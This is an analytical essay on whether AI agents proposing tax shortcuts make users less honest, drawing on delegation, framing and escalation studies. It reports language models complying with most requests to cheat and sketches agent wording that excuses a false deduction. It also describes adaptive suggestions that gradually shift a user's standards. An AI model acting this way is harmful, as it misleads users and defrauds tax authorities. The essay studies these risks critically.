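The bias can also favor accountants. If people hire accountants because they fear the tax office, as the Austrian survey suggests, clients are more cautious than people who file alone. Comparing the two groups could make accountants look harmless even if their suggestions push cautious clients into claims they would not otherwise have made.

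Researchers would learn more by following the same clients when an accountant retires and a colleague takes over, because the clients did not choose the timing or, at first, the replacement. If their claims shift towards those of the new accountant's other clients, advice is a likely cause. But researchers would have to track everyone who leaves, since the clients most willing to cut corners may be the first to look for another accountant who will help them do it.

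### Random advice about lunch

An experiment can avoid the problem by assigning the adviser at random. In *CPAs vs. AI Tax Advisors*, Swider asked 302 people interested in running a business about Alex, a fictional web developer who eats lunch at a café during video meetings with clients and wants to know whether the meals are deductible. In four of the five groups, Alex consults either a chatbot or a CPA (certified public accountant). The adviser calls this a grey area, then says either that the meals are deductible or that they aren't. Participants predicted whether Alex would deduct them and rated how sure they were, which gave a score from −10 (certainly won't deduct) to 10 (certainly will).

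The group that saw no advice averaged 3.97, so people already leaned towards the deduction. Aggressive advice raised the score and conservative advice pushed it below zero, whether the advice came from the CPA or the chatbot. Participants expected Alex to rely more on aggressive advice than on conservative advice, and somewhat more on the CPA than on the chatbot. They saw the CPA as more expert and more committed to cutting Alex's tax, and these two perceptions explained why they expected Alex to rely more on the CPA. They also thought the CPA cared more about Alex, but that made no difference to expected reliance.

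Conservative advice worked here, but advice to be honest failed in the die-roll task. A likely reason is that the die-roll players already knew what honesty required, while Swider's participants did not know the rule about lunches. If so, an agent could restrain the freelancer by explaining why the Denver flights are doubtful, but a general appeal to honesty would do little. This is only a hypothesis, because the two studies' designs differ in many ways.

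Swider's results probably overstate the effect of real advice. Participants were predicting someone else's behaviour and had no money at stake. Those who read that an expert had told Alex the meals weren't deductible were nearly repeating the text when they predicted that he wouldn't deduct them. Alex had also asked for the advice, so the study didn't test unasked advice. Swider told all participants that the average chance of an audit is below 1%, which may explain why they leaned towards the deduction, whereas clients in older studies were more cautious.

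### How an agent differs from an accountant

The experiments give some reason to think that people respond to AI advisers much as they do to human ones. But an accountant's restraint depends partly on circumstances an agent does not share.

One of these is liability. US tax preparers work under professional standards and legal rules, but Swider notes that the rules do not treat tax software companies as preparers, because their products provide only "mechanical assistance". That description suits a program that adds up receipts better than an agent that argues for the Denver deduction. *Equilibrium Enforcement and Compliance in the Presence of Tax Practitioners* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1991) models a case where penalties on practitioners are low and their help saves a lot of effort. Taxpayers then choose to use practitioners, the tax agency would prefer that they didn't, and using a practitioner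 is associated with lower compliance. An agent would fit those conditions if it saved hours of work and its maker faced no penalty for bad suggestions, although this result comes from theory and not from tax returns.

*Determinants of Tax Professionals' Advice Aggressiveness and Fees* found no sign that advisers charge more for aggressive advice. If they gain from giving it, they may do so by keeping clients. A company that sells subscriptions to an agent also has a motive to keep its customers, and it can measure what makes them stay far more precisely than an accountant can.

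US standards allow CPAs to act as advocates for their clients, which encourages them to look for savings and, in Swider's experiment, made people more willing to rely on them. But the profession also expects them to know where the rules are clear. An agent has no licence to lose, so whether it leaves out the beach holiday depends on its training and the company's policies.

An accountant known for bold claims attracts bold clients, and cautious people can stay away. Few people choose a general-purpose agent for its attitude to travel deductions, so reputation should sort its users less. That would make the effect of suggestions easier to study, but a careless update could also put doubtful ideas in front of millions of cautious users who would never have hired a bold accountant.

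Some of the matching between people and advisers may happen during the conversation instead. ChatGPT tended to endorse people's plans in Maier and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that an agent could give bold advice to a bold freelancer and careful advice to a nervous one, even if neither had sought it out.

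## How delegation lowers ethical restraint

Players who read dishonest advice in the die-roll task still had to tell the lie themselves. But an agent that proposes calling the freelancer's beach week a client visit can also enter it on the tax return, so the freelancer may only have to type a one-word approval. Several experiments have found that people behave less ethically when they hand a task over than when they do it themselves, though a few have found the opposite.

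### Avoiding self-blame

The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people keep to their moral standards largely because they would blame themselves for breaking them. He used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people switch off this self-blame without giving up their standards. An agent's suggestion could easily include three of these ways.

People displace responsibility when they treat their own actions as someone else's. An agent might encourage this by writing, "I'll take care of the classification, so you don't need to decide anything." Softened language gives the act a milder name, as in "We could optimise how the beach week is categorised." An agent could also minimise the harm by saying, "It's a small amount, and nobody will be worse off."

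A freelancer who cheats alone has to think up such excuses, whereas an agent can supply them when it suggests cheating. It is unclear how well an excuse works when it comes from an agent. Players in the study by Leib and colleagues mostly held themselves responsible for what they reported, regardless of who had advised them.

Automation may weaken self-blame. The engineer Mary Cummings, who studied interfaces for controlling weapons, used the term "moral buffer" for the distance an interface can put between people and the consequences of their actions. In *The power to harm*, Gratch and Fast (2022) apply a similar idea to AI assistants. They draw on research into organisations, where people who act through others can believe they are behaving ethically while being less kind to those affected. Such people also receive less blame for lapses and expect less retribution. Gratch and Fast conclude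 from a series of studies that people may also be more willing to deceive when they act through an AI agent.

One explanation, from Gratch's *How AI Will Change the Workplace* (2023), is that colleagues who deal with each other directly form bonds and object to bad behaviour, and that these checks weaken when they deal through an assistant. This fits haggling with a client better than filing a tax return, because the freelancer never meets the other taxpayers, with or without an assistant.

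### Delegating to people

Economists have studied delegation between people with the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money with another who has no say. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) let participants choose a human agent to make the division for them. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) recounts that participants tended to choose the agents who gave away least, and that donations were lower than when people decided directly. Participants could get a selfish division through their choice of agent, without having to ask for one.

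When Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) added the threat of punishment, people delegated more often because doing so shifted the punishment onto the agent. But the agents now risked punishment and tended to choose fairer divisions, so the outcomes were about as fair as without delegation. In another experiment, described by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, Gawn and Innes found that merely having the option to delegate made people less generous. Some who would have been generous when choosing directly used the delegate as cover for giving less. Erat (2013) studied lying and found that some people would rather delegate a decision about deceiving someone than make it themselves.

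The human agents in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment showed restraint because they feared punishment. When the delegate is an AI agent, that fear is absent, and so is the liability an accountant would have.

### Four ways to report a die roll

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the form of an instruction affects how much cheating people ask for. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent per reported point. The rolls totalled 35, and reporting ten sixes would have earned 60 cents, so cheating could gain them at most 25 cents.

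In Study 1, the researchers randomly divided 597 people into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. Each of the other three had to instruct a simple machine through a different delegation interface, meaning the form in which a principal gives instructions. In Study 2, another 801 people took part under the same conditions, except that those with a machine could choose to report the rolls themselves.

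| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Honest (approx.) | 95% interval, Study 1 | 95% interval, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Typed in each roll | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Machine, with explicit rules | Wrote what to report for each of the six possible rolls | 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Machine, with training data | Picked one of three sets of example reports | 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
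| Machine, with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Part of this slope may come from how the researchers classified people as honest. Only the lowest of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been "honest" 14% of the time, compared with 33% for people choosing at random among three datasets. Setting the dial one notch above the lowest counted as partial cheating, even though it raised the total by only about four cents. The 15% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much people cheated. But the ordering of the interfaces looks sound, because the main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported rolls themselves, which do not depend on the number of options.

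The Study 2 figures for the three machine groups cover only the people who chose to delegate, about half of each group. Those people might have been unusually keen to cheat, but that probably doesn't explain the result, because the rates closely match those in Study 1, where nobody had a choice.

### What plausible deniability explains

Köbis and colleagues attribute much of the difference to plausible deniability, the ability to tell oneself or others that one did not ask for the wrongdoing. To cheat with explicit rules, participants had to write something like "if the roll is 1, report 6". With the dial, they could ask for profit without saying how the machine should get it.

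In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview with two of the researchers, Zoe Rahwan compares this to the difference between telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form and telling them to "minimize my tax burden" while looking the other way. She adds that the ambiguity also protects people from others' judgment. A log can show that a user asked an AI to maximise profit, but not whether the user meant it innocently.

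The freelancer's request to "find everything we can class as business" is ambiguous in the same way. If the agent includes the beach week, the freelancer can say, and may believe, that they only wanted what the rules allow.

About a quarter of the people who wrote explicit rules asked for cheating, compared with 5% of those who reported for themselves, a gap the researchers had not expected. Deniability does not explain all the cheating in these two studies, because someone who writes "if 1, report 6" cannot plausibly deny asking for a false report. Perhaps writing a dishonest rule once is easier than typing a false number again and again, or perhaps seeing the machine do the reporting creates enough distance by itself.

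About 50% of participants chose to delegate with each interface, although the researchers had predicted that more would do so when they could use the dial or the datasets. Participants seem to have used the ambiguity for deniability when it was there, without seeking it out. This matters for agents because users rarely choose how a suggestion reaches them.

There is also little direct evidence about what people felt. When the researchers asked about guilt, responsibility and fear of punishment at the end, they found no clear pattern in the answers. It is reasonable to interpret the behaviour as showing that delegation reduces guilt, but these measures do not confirm it.

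### Calling it cheating

The dial differed from the other interfaces in at least two ways. It hid what the machine would do, and it gave the dishonest option a respectable name. In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues tested the effects of these two differences separately in an experiment with 788 people, all of whom used the dial.

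Half of them could see a preview of what the machine would report at each setting. Independently, half saw the original labels and half saw a dial that ran from "maximize honesty" to "maximize cheating". The labels did not affect how the machine behaved.

The preview did not significantly change the settings people chose, which averaged 4.28 out of 7 with it and 4.09 without it. People did use the preview, trying more settings before deciding (7.5 on average, compared with 2.8) and predicting their earnings more accurately. Apparently, uncertainty about exactly how the machine would cheat had not been what made cheating easy.

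The labels did make a difference.

| Labels on the dial | Average setting | Chose no over-reporting | Chose the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and profit | 4.80 | 11% | 31% |
| Honesty and cheating | 3.56 | 30% | 20% |

In Bandura's terms, the original dial worked through softened language. People could know exactly what the machine would do and still ask for it, as long as the dial was labelled "profit". People who saw the original labels also rated a high setting as more morally permissible and felt they had been more honest. But they gave these ratings afterwards, so some may have been justifying what they had already done. Guilt was low in every group.

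Even so, 70% of the people who saw the word "cheating" asked for at least some over-reporting, and one in five asked for as much as possible. Participants may also have held back partly because the new labels made it obvious which answer the researchers would disapprove of. An agent that plainly names wrongdoing may restrain its user in a similar way, but the size of the effect could be quite different when the user stands to gain a lower tax bill rather than a few pence.

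### Requests in ordinary language

In Study 3, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in their own words, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. The writers said they had intended about 25% of the instructions to ask for cheating. That is close to the rate with explicit rules and far below the rate with the dial, which is not how people usually instruct an agent. Instructions for humans and instructions for machines did not differ significantly.

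Independent human raters classed 40% of the instructions as dishonest, more than the writers themselves did. Most of the difference was in partial cheating, a label the raters gave to 25% of the instructions and the writers to only 10%. Some writers may have hinted at cheating in words they could later disown, but the raters may also have read dishonesty into clumsy phrasing.

Study 4 replaced the dice with a tax task. After excluding likely bots and people who wrote unusable instructions, the researchers had 695 participants, who earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it. A 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross. On average, participants wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0%. The difference is statistically significant but small, at roughly 74 cents of tax for every $100 earned. Köbis and colleagues point out that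 it would add up across a whole country, but it does not suggest that people lose their scruples when they talk to a machine.

These results make the figures for the dial less alarming. They also match the freelancer's situation most closely, because the freelancer types requests in ordinary language. But ordinary language can be as precise as a rule or as vague as a goal, and an average across all the instructions can't show whether the vague ones made cheating easier.

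The studies also can't show what people would have asked for without any prompting. Before writing, every participant watched a short video of an agent carrying out honest, partly dishonest and fully dishonest instructions, some of them indirectly worded. Similar videos came before all the tasks to help people understand what the agent could do, but they also presented cheating as an option. A study of proactive suggestions would need a group that had not seen such examples of cheating.

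After doing the task themselves and delegating it to both kinds of agent, 74% of participants in each of the die-roll and tax studies said they would rather do it themselves in future. Most of those who had asked an agent to cheat said the same. But reporting ten die rolls takes only a minute, and people may be more willing to delegate a longer task, such as going through a year's receipts.

### Whether the agent does as it is told

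The larger difference between people and machines was in how often they complied with requests to cheat. Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions from Study 3 to 975 human agents, who could earn up to 50 cents by doing what the principal wanted. About half refused requests to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79%.

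In the tax task in Köbis and colleagues' working paper, human agents fully complied with 26% of requests to declare nothing, compared with 61% for machines. Humans were no more likely than machines to declare the full income, which both did in 35% of cases. Instead, they more often compromised by declaring part of it, in 39% of cases compared with 4% for machines.

The researchers also tried to stop the models from cheating by adding one of three messages. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity, the second said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third flatly prohibited misreporting. They put each message either in the system prompt, where a company sets a model's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's request.

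GPT-4 mostly became honest with any of the six combinations. In the die-roll task, the three newer models still complied in most cases unless the prohibition came at the end of the user's request. The tax task was easier to protect, because all three messages worked fairly well for every model except Llama when placed at the end of the request. A company could add such a prohibition automatically, but it would have to write one for each kind of cheating it could foresee. The Denver trip would be hard to cover because the company can't simply prohibit a claim that may be lawful.

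These models all date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates should not be generalized to agents in use in late 2026. Results were more mixed in Ling and colleagues' newer financial tests, where some models broke rules at a user's request far less often than others. The tasks are too different to show a trend, but they do show that we can no longer assume an agent will obey.

More compliant agents produce more cheating even if people don't ask for it more often. If 100 people ask for a fully false report, human agents who comply 40% of the time produce 40 false reports, and machines that comply 95% of the time produce 95. An agent's refusal can also show the freelancer that a request went too far, a signal that is missing when the agent both proposes the beach lie and carries it out.

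People who delegate can avoid refusals by choosing their agent carefully. In a further study, Köbis and colleagues let people pick an agent after seeing how it had reported past die rolls. People preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber found a similar pattern with generosity. Users seldom see such a record outside the laboratory, but an unrequested suggestion about Denver would give them a good idea of what an agent is willing to do.

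### When the user only says yes

None of these experiments included an agent that offered suggestions unprompted. Any conclusion drawn from them about proactive suggestions is an inference that nobody appears to have tested.

The freelancer who replies "yes" to a proposal doesn't have to write an improper request, much as participants who used the dial didn't have to write a dishonest rule. Unlike a goal, which is vague, a proposal can be as explicit as the agent makes it. The freelancer can agree to "I can optimise how Denver is categorised" without admitting what they are agreeing to. But if the agent writes that the claim would pass off a mostly personal trip as work, a "yes" is hard to explain away, and the log contains both the proposal and the answer.

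The table below reuses the earlier Denver calculation, where the deduction was worth $48 on average, to show how this could change the outcome. The discomfort values in the second and fourth rows are invented to represent the effect of wording, and the other inputs are unchanged.

| What the agent writes | Discomfort | Effort | Value minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $30 | $25 | −$7 |
| "I can optimise how Denver is categorised." | $10 | $1 | $37 |
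| "I can class the Denver flights as business." | $30 | $1 | $17 |
| "I can claim the flights, but that means passing off a mostly personal trip as work." | $60 | $1 | −$13 |

The freelancer accepts the vague and neutral offers but declines the explicit one. The explicit offer has the same result as silence, though, because this freelancer would not have asked anyway. Explicit wording reduces improper requests only among people who would have made them unprompted but still mind hearing them described. For example, someone whose discomfort is normally $20 would ask unprompted, since $48 − $20 − $25 = $3. If the explicit wording adds $30 of discomfort, they decline, since $48 − $50 − $1 = −$3.

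The wording of a suggestion may therefore determine whether it makes users bolder or more cautious. The best evidence is Engelmann and colleagues' experiment, but it tested labels on a dial that participants had to use, whereas users can ignore a suggestion.

If the proposal is worded plainly, the freelancer can no longer say "I didn't know it was improper" but can still say "it wasn't my idea". Unlike someone who sets a dial, someone who accepts a proposal did not start the process. That excuse seems to have been weak for the die-roll players, who told the lie themselves, but it may be stronger when the agent both suggests the idea and fills in the form.

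An agent can also mention a rule without saying that breaking it is wrong. Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing assistants usually mentioned the rule and recommended the violation anyway. An agent that writes "strictly speaking this is personal travel, but audits are rare" discloses the problem and offers an excuse for it in the same sentence.

### When delegation makes people more cooperative

Some experiments found the opposite. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch studied social dilemmas, in which each person gains by being selfish but everyone loses if all are selfish. They found that people programmed autonomous vehicles to cooperate more than they did when driving themselves. The experiments had 1,225 volunteers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines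 Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019).

The result surprised the researchers because earlier work on human intermediaries had led them to expect more selfishness, Gratch recalls in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*. Their explanation is that programming a machine makes short-term rewards less prominent, so people think more about wider goals.

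Fernández Domingos and colleagues found a similar pattern in groups of six. Each player started with 40 units of money and could put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common fund in each of ten rounds. Players kept their remaining money if the fund reached 120, but had a 90% chance of losing it all if the fund fell short. The group would meet the target exactly if everyone put in 2 units each round, but each player was better off if somebody else paid.

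Of the 12 groups whose members played for themselves, 66.7% reached the target, compared with 87% of the 15 groups whose members each picked a ready-made agent to play for them and 87.5% of the eight groups who programmed their own. Chance could easily account for the gap, since four of the 12 groups without agents failed and three of the 23 with agents did. Payoffs varied more between players when agents played for them.

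The researchers suggest that an agent can work as a commitment device, which holds people to a plan they might otherwise abandon. A player who has chosen an agent that always contributes can't hold back in round six if the others look greedy. Choosing in advance may matter more than using an agent. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe another study by de Melo in which people were just as fair when they stated beforehand what they would do in each situation.

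People can be less scrupulous when programming an agent. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked 741 people to imagine an important negotiation, such as buying a house, and rate their willingness to use various tactics. Those who imagined programming an agent endorsed deceptive tactics more than those who imagined negotiating themselves (4.17 versus 3.86 on a seven-point scale). The difference appeared mainly among less experienced negotiators.

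That study is hypothetical and the effect is modest, but it gives some reason to doubt that plain wording restrains people. The questionnaire described the tactics openly, including denying information that the agent knows to be true, yet people were still more willing to authorise an agent to use them than to use them themselves. But many people regard bluffing as part of negotiation, so an open description of it may bother them less than the word "cheating" on a dial.

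Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) review both sets of findings in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* and leave open whether delegation makes people more or less honest and cooperative. The findings probably conflict partly because the tasks differed. Selfish players in the group game could lose everything, while misreporting a die roll simply paid more. Contributing nothing also involved no lie or broken rule, and the ready-made agents were explicit enough that nobody could pick one that never contributes and claim to have meant something else.

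Planning ahead is not enough to keep people honest. Participants who wrote explicit rules for the die-roll machine decided everything in advance and left no ambiguity, yet they were less honest than those who reported each roll themselves. Planning ahead may help mainly when the temptation grows during the task, as it does for a player who watches others hold back.

A proactive suggestion tends to arrive at that point. A freelancer who tells the agent in January to claim only what would survive an audit decides while the tax bill is still abstract. If the agent offers in April to class Denver as business, and shows the saving beside the offer, the freelancer decides again, this time knowing how much money they would save.

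## Whether one accepted shortcut leads to a bolder request

Suppose the freelancer accepts the agent's shortcut for the Denver flights in April. When the next batch of receipts arrives, they might ask the agent to do the same for the beach week, partly because they accepted the first shortcut. Psychologists have studied similar escalation between people for sixty years, but the evidence that small steps lead to larger ones is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests.

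### A small request before a large one

The foot-in-the-door effect is the tendency to agree to a large request more readily after agreeing to a small one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser named it in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). In one experiment, they phoned housewives in California with a few questions about household soap. Three days later, they asked whether a team of men could spend two hours cataloguing the products in the house. About 53% of these women agreed, compared with 22% of women who heard only the large request. In another, they asked people to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their lawn. Among people they had first asked to display a small sign, 76% agreed, compared with 17% of people who had received no earlier request.

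Later studies found smaller effects. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) combined 37 results in which both requests were for help with a good cause, such as promoting a blood drive and then giving blood. The average effect was 0.44 standard deviations (95% interval 0.29 to 0.59). If 30% of people would agree to the large request on its own, an effect of this size would raise that to a little under 50%.

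These studies averaged only 96 participants. With two equal groups, a study of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.57 or more, so some studies that found nothing may have gone unpublished. One of the statistical checks for missing results suggested that some were missing, but correcting for this barely changed the estimate. Ferguson and colleagues knew of no large replication.

The foot-in-the-door effect fits an agent that proposes Denver in April and the beach in May. It fits less well when a freelancer types the second request unprompted, because Freedman and Fraser studied people agreeing to requests rather than making them. Helping a good cause may also give people a flattering self-image to live up to, and claiming a doubtful tax deduction is unlikely to do that.

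Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, attributes the effect to several processes that can work against each other. People who have agreed once may see themselves as the kind of person who agrees to such things, but a second request can also provoke reactance, the urge to resist pressure. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied who made the second request and whether it came immediately or two days later. Compared with people who heard only the large request, participants agreed more often in three of the four combinations, but less often when the same person asked again immediately. An agent that brings up the beach in the same conversation as Denver may therefore put the freelancer off, while one that waits a month may not.

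### Approving a little more each time

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) tested whether people overlook misconduct that grows slowly. In the first experiment, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar of pennies and decided whether to approve someone else's estimate of the money inside. They earned 4% of each estimate they approved, so inflated estimates paid more. But there was a one-in-ten chance of a check, with a $5 penalty for approving an estimate more than 10% out.

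The jar always held about $10. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to $14. The other group saw estimates climb by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw identical estimates, the second group approved 52% of them and the first group 24%.

In a second experiment, participants then estimated the contents of the jar themselves and earned money only if they were close. Those who had seen the slow climb guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 for those who had seen the jump. The slow climb seems to have changed what participants considered normal, as well as what they were willing to accept.

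Max Bazerman no longer stands by the paper. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a site where Francesca Gino's collaborators report where the data in their joint papers came from, that a direct replication of a representative study had not confirmed the original results. He also reported that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four experiments and that he had never had access to the raw data. The 52% and 24% are therefore very weak evidence, though they would be highly relevant if they were sound, because a person approving estimates is in much the same position as a user approving an agent's proposals.

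Welsh and colleagues studied people's own cheating in *The Slippery Slope* (2015). Participants solved problems for money over three rounds and threw away their worksheets before leaving. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, hidden codes let the researchers match each worksheet to the answers that person handed in.

Big Think quotes the researchers as saying that, among people whose rewards rose gradually, 50% cheated in the first round, for 25 cents a problem, and 60% cheated in the last, for $2.50 a problem. Among people who could not cheat in the first two rounds, about 30% cheated in the last.

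The rise from 50% to 60% is weak evidence of escalation, because the reward had grown tenfold. The gap between 60% and 30% is stronger evidence, since both groups faced the same temptation in the last round. Welsh and colleagues attribute this gap to moral disengagement, in which people gradually get used to excusing themselves. But people who had cheated twice had also learned that nobody stopped them. A freelancer who deducts the Denver flights and hears nothing from the IRS learns something similar, and could become bolder without their standards changing.

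### Whether lying grows with practice

Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016) reported in *The brain adapts to dishonesty* that self-serving dishonesty grows with repetition, a result also described in the review *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*. They too used jars of pennies, but here people gave the estimates themselves, and the rewards sometimes made it profitable to mislead. Brain scans showed a weakening response in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and the size of the drop predicted how much the person's dishonesty would grow on the next trial.

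In Scientific American's *Liar, Liar*, co-author Tali Sharot says that people who cheat on their taxes, for example, feel bad the first time, which holds them back, but feel less bad the next time. Tom Johnstone, a neuroscientist who was not involved, called the idea intriguing but wanted a replication with more participants.

Another co-author, Dan Ariely, worked with Gino and Bazerman on a 2012 paper about signing a form at the top to encourage honesty. FORRT, which tracks replications, lists that paper as retracted and records a failed replication from 2020. Ethics Unwrapped's *Learning from an Academic Scandal* describes substantial evidence of fraud in two studies the paper relied on, and notes that both Gino and Ariely deny wrongdoing. The retraction concerns different data and does not show a problem with the study by Garrett and colleagues, but it does make results from unconnected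 teams more valuable.

Those results mostly do not show escalation. Belot and van de Ven (2019), in *Is Dishonesty Persistent?*, cite a review by Abeler and colleagues of 90 experiments using die rolls or close variants such as coin tosses. When people reported repeatedly, they showed no clear tendency to become more or less honest. In the first experiment of *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, dishonesty if anything declined over time. The paper attributes the difference from Garrett and colleagues' result to how participants were paid. Garrett and colleagues paid people for one randomly chosen trial, while this experiment paid for every correct one, so its participants may have adapted to the money as well as to the guilt.

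Even if the rate of lying stays flat over time, one lie may still make the next more likely, because other influences may cancel out the effect. Belot and van de Ven therefore changed the incentive to lie halfway through. In their first experiment, with 138 students, sellers privately saw whether a product was good or bad and then talked to a buyer. With high incentives, a seller earned €30 if the buyer believed the product was good and nothing otherwise. With low incentives, the seller earned €18 if the buyer believed it was good and €12 otherwise. The table shows how often sellers with a bad product lied about it.

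| Order of incentives | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| High, then low | 87% | 27% |
| Low, then high | 48% | 54% |

After their incentives fell, sellers who had started with high incentives lied less often than sellers who had faced low incentives from the start. A lying habit would have had the opposite effect. The result looks like compensation for earlier lies, but a second experiment with 188 people suggests that lying generally declined over time, because it also fell in a group whose incentives stayed low throughout. After accounting for this decline, Belot and van de Ven found neither persistent dishonesty nor statistically significant compensation.

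This suggests that if the freelancer makes a doubtful claim in a year with a frightening tax bill, they won't necessarily make another in an easier year. But the experiment did not test gradually increasing temptation, the condition in which Welsh and colleagues found their effect.

*When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (Reeck and Ariely, 2025) provides the most recent evidence for escalation. In its six experiments, repeated transgressions could tip people into cheating continuously. Drawing people's attention to their own self-interest made this less likely. This evidence is not fully independent of the study by Garrett and colleagues, because the two papers share an author.

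### Making up for a lapse

People may also respond to a lapse by behaving better. In a 1969 experiment by Carlsmith and Gross, participants who believed they had given someone painful electric shocks were more likely to later volunteer for an environmental campaign. Ferguson and colleagues combined 132 results from studies in which people did, remembered or imagined something wrong and then faced another moral choice. When the choice was whether to do something good, the lapse increased good behaviour by 0.27 standard deviations. Correcting for missing studies reduced this to 0.12 with one method and to about zero with another, so the effect may be weak or absent.

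Only 18 of the results measured whether people went on to do something else wrong, the outcome that matters for escalation. The average effect was almost exactly zero, with a 95% interval from 0.28 towards more wrongdoing to 0.24 towards less. The pooled results provide no evidence that one lapse generally leads to another, but they can't rule out a modest effect in either direction.

When people do compensate, they add good deeds without cutting back on bad ones. A freelancer who feels guilty about the Denver deduction might give $50 to charity and still deduct the next doubtful trip.

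How people think about a lapse may matter too. Ferguson and colleagues describe an experiment by Cornelissen and colleagues in which people recalled something unethical they had done. Those who thought about it in terms of abstract values cheated more afterwards, while those who thought about its immediate consequences cheated less. Across the pooled studies, however, whether the task focused on behaviour or on the person's identity made no reliable difference.

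### Proposals that go too far

If an agent opens by proposing the beach lie, the freelancer may stop trusting it, or at least firmly refuse. But refusing an extreme proposal can make a moderate one look reasonable. In the door-in-the-face technique, someone makes a request so large that the other person turns it down, then makes the smaller one they wanted all along.

*The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012) combined 35 years of research on the door-in-the-face technique. The technique had a small effect on whether people said yes (a correlation of 0.126) and no statistically significant effect on whether they did what they had agreed to (0.052). If half of all the people in a study said yes, the first correlation would mean about 56% did so with the technique and 44% without it. If half followed through, the second would mean about 53% did so with the technique and 47% without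 it.

With most requests, people have time to change their minds between agreeing and acting, but an agent can remove that delay. If the freelancer types "fine, just Denver then" and the agent immediately fills in the form, the freelancer only has to agree. The larger figure may therefore be the better guide, although none of this research was about tax or AI.

Turning down the beach lie may also make the freelancer feel they have been honest. Psychologists call it moral licensing when a good deed makes people more willing to do something bad. Monin and Miller (2001) found that people given the chance to reject openly prejudiced statements were then more likely to make a discriminatory choice in an imaginary hiring task. The original effect was 0.87 standard deviations, but a large replication across many laboratories found only 0.15. In Ferguson and colleagues' analysis, studies that measured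 bad behaviour had an average effect of 0.25, which fell to about zero after correction for missing studies.

A user could therefore reject an extreme proposal and still make a bolder request than they would have made on their own. A freelancer who would have claimed only the mileage without a suggestion (0 on the 0-to-3 scale) might refuse the beach week the agent proposed (a 3) and settle on Denver (a 2).

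### A model of shifting standards

A simple model helps show when small steps would add up. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

Let n be the number of personal days that the freelancer thinks a business trip can normally include. Let s be the number of personal days in a trip that the agent proposes to deduct. Each time the freelancer accepts a proposal, n moves part of the way towards s:

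n' = n + a(s − n)

Here n' is the new value of n, and a is the share of the gap that one acceptance closes. If a is 0.3, n starts at 2, and the agent keeps proposing trips with 10 personal days, n rises to 4.4, then 6.08, then 7.26. The remaining gap shrinks by 30% each time, so the steps get smaller and n levels off at 10.

Suppose the agent adapts to the freelancer by always proposing two more personal days than n, the number the freelancer considers normal. The gap never shrinks, so n rises by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 days with each proposal, without limit.

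| Accepted suggestions | n if s is always 10 | n if s is always n + 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| 14 | 9.9 | 10.4 |
| 30 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

The fixed proposal moves the freelancer further at first, and the adaptive one overtakes it only at the fourteenth suggestion. But the table applies only if the freelancer accepts every suggestion. If they refuse any trip with more than five personal days beyond n, the number they consider normal, they turn down the fixed proposal every time and n stays at 2. The adaptive proposal is never more than two days beyond n, so they keep accepting it.

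The danger therefore comes mainly from suggestions that adapt to the user. This can happen without the company intending it, because training an agent on which suggestions users accept can push it towards proposals that each user is only just willing to approve.

The endless rise also depends on nothing pulling the freelancer back. Suppose that between suggestions n returns a share r of the way to its starting value:

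n' = n + a(s − n) − r(n − 2)

With r at 0.1, the adaptive agent's influence ends at n = 8, where 0.6 = 0.1(n − 2). With r at 0.3, it ends at n = 4. Lying dropped sharply when Belot and van de Ven lowered the incentives, which suggests that people can return to their old standards quickly. Welsh and colleagues' results suggest that they may not do so while the temptation keeps growing. Nobody has measured a or r for people using an agent, so we can't use the model to choose between these two possibilities.

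### Testing escalation with an agent

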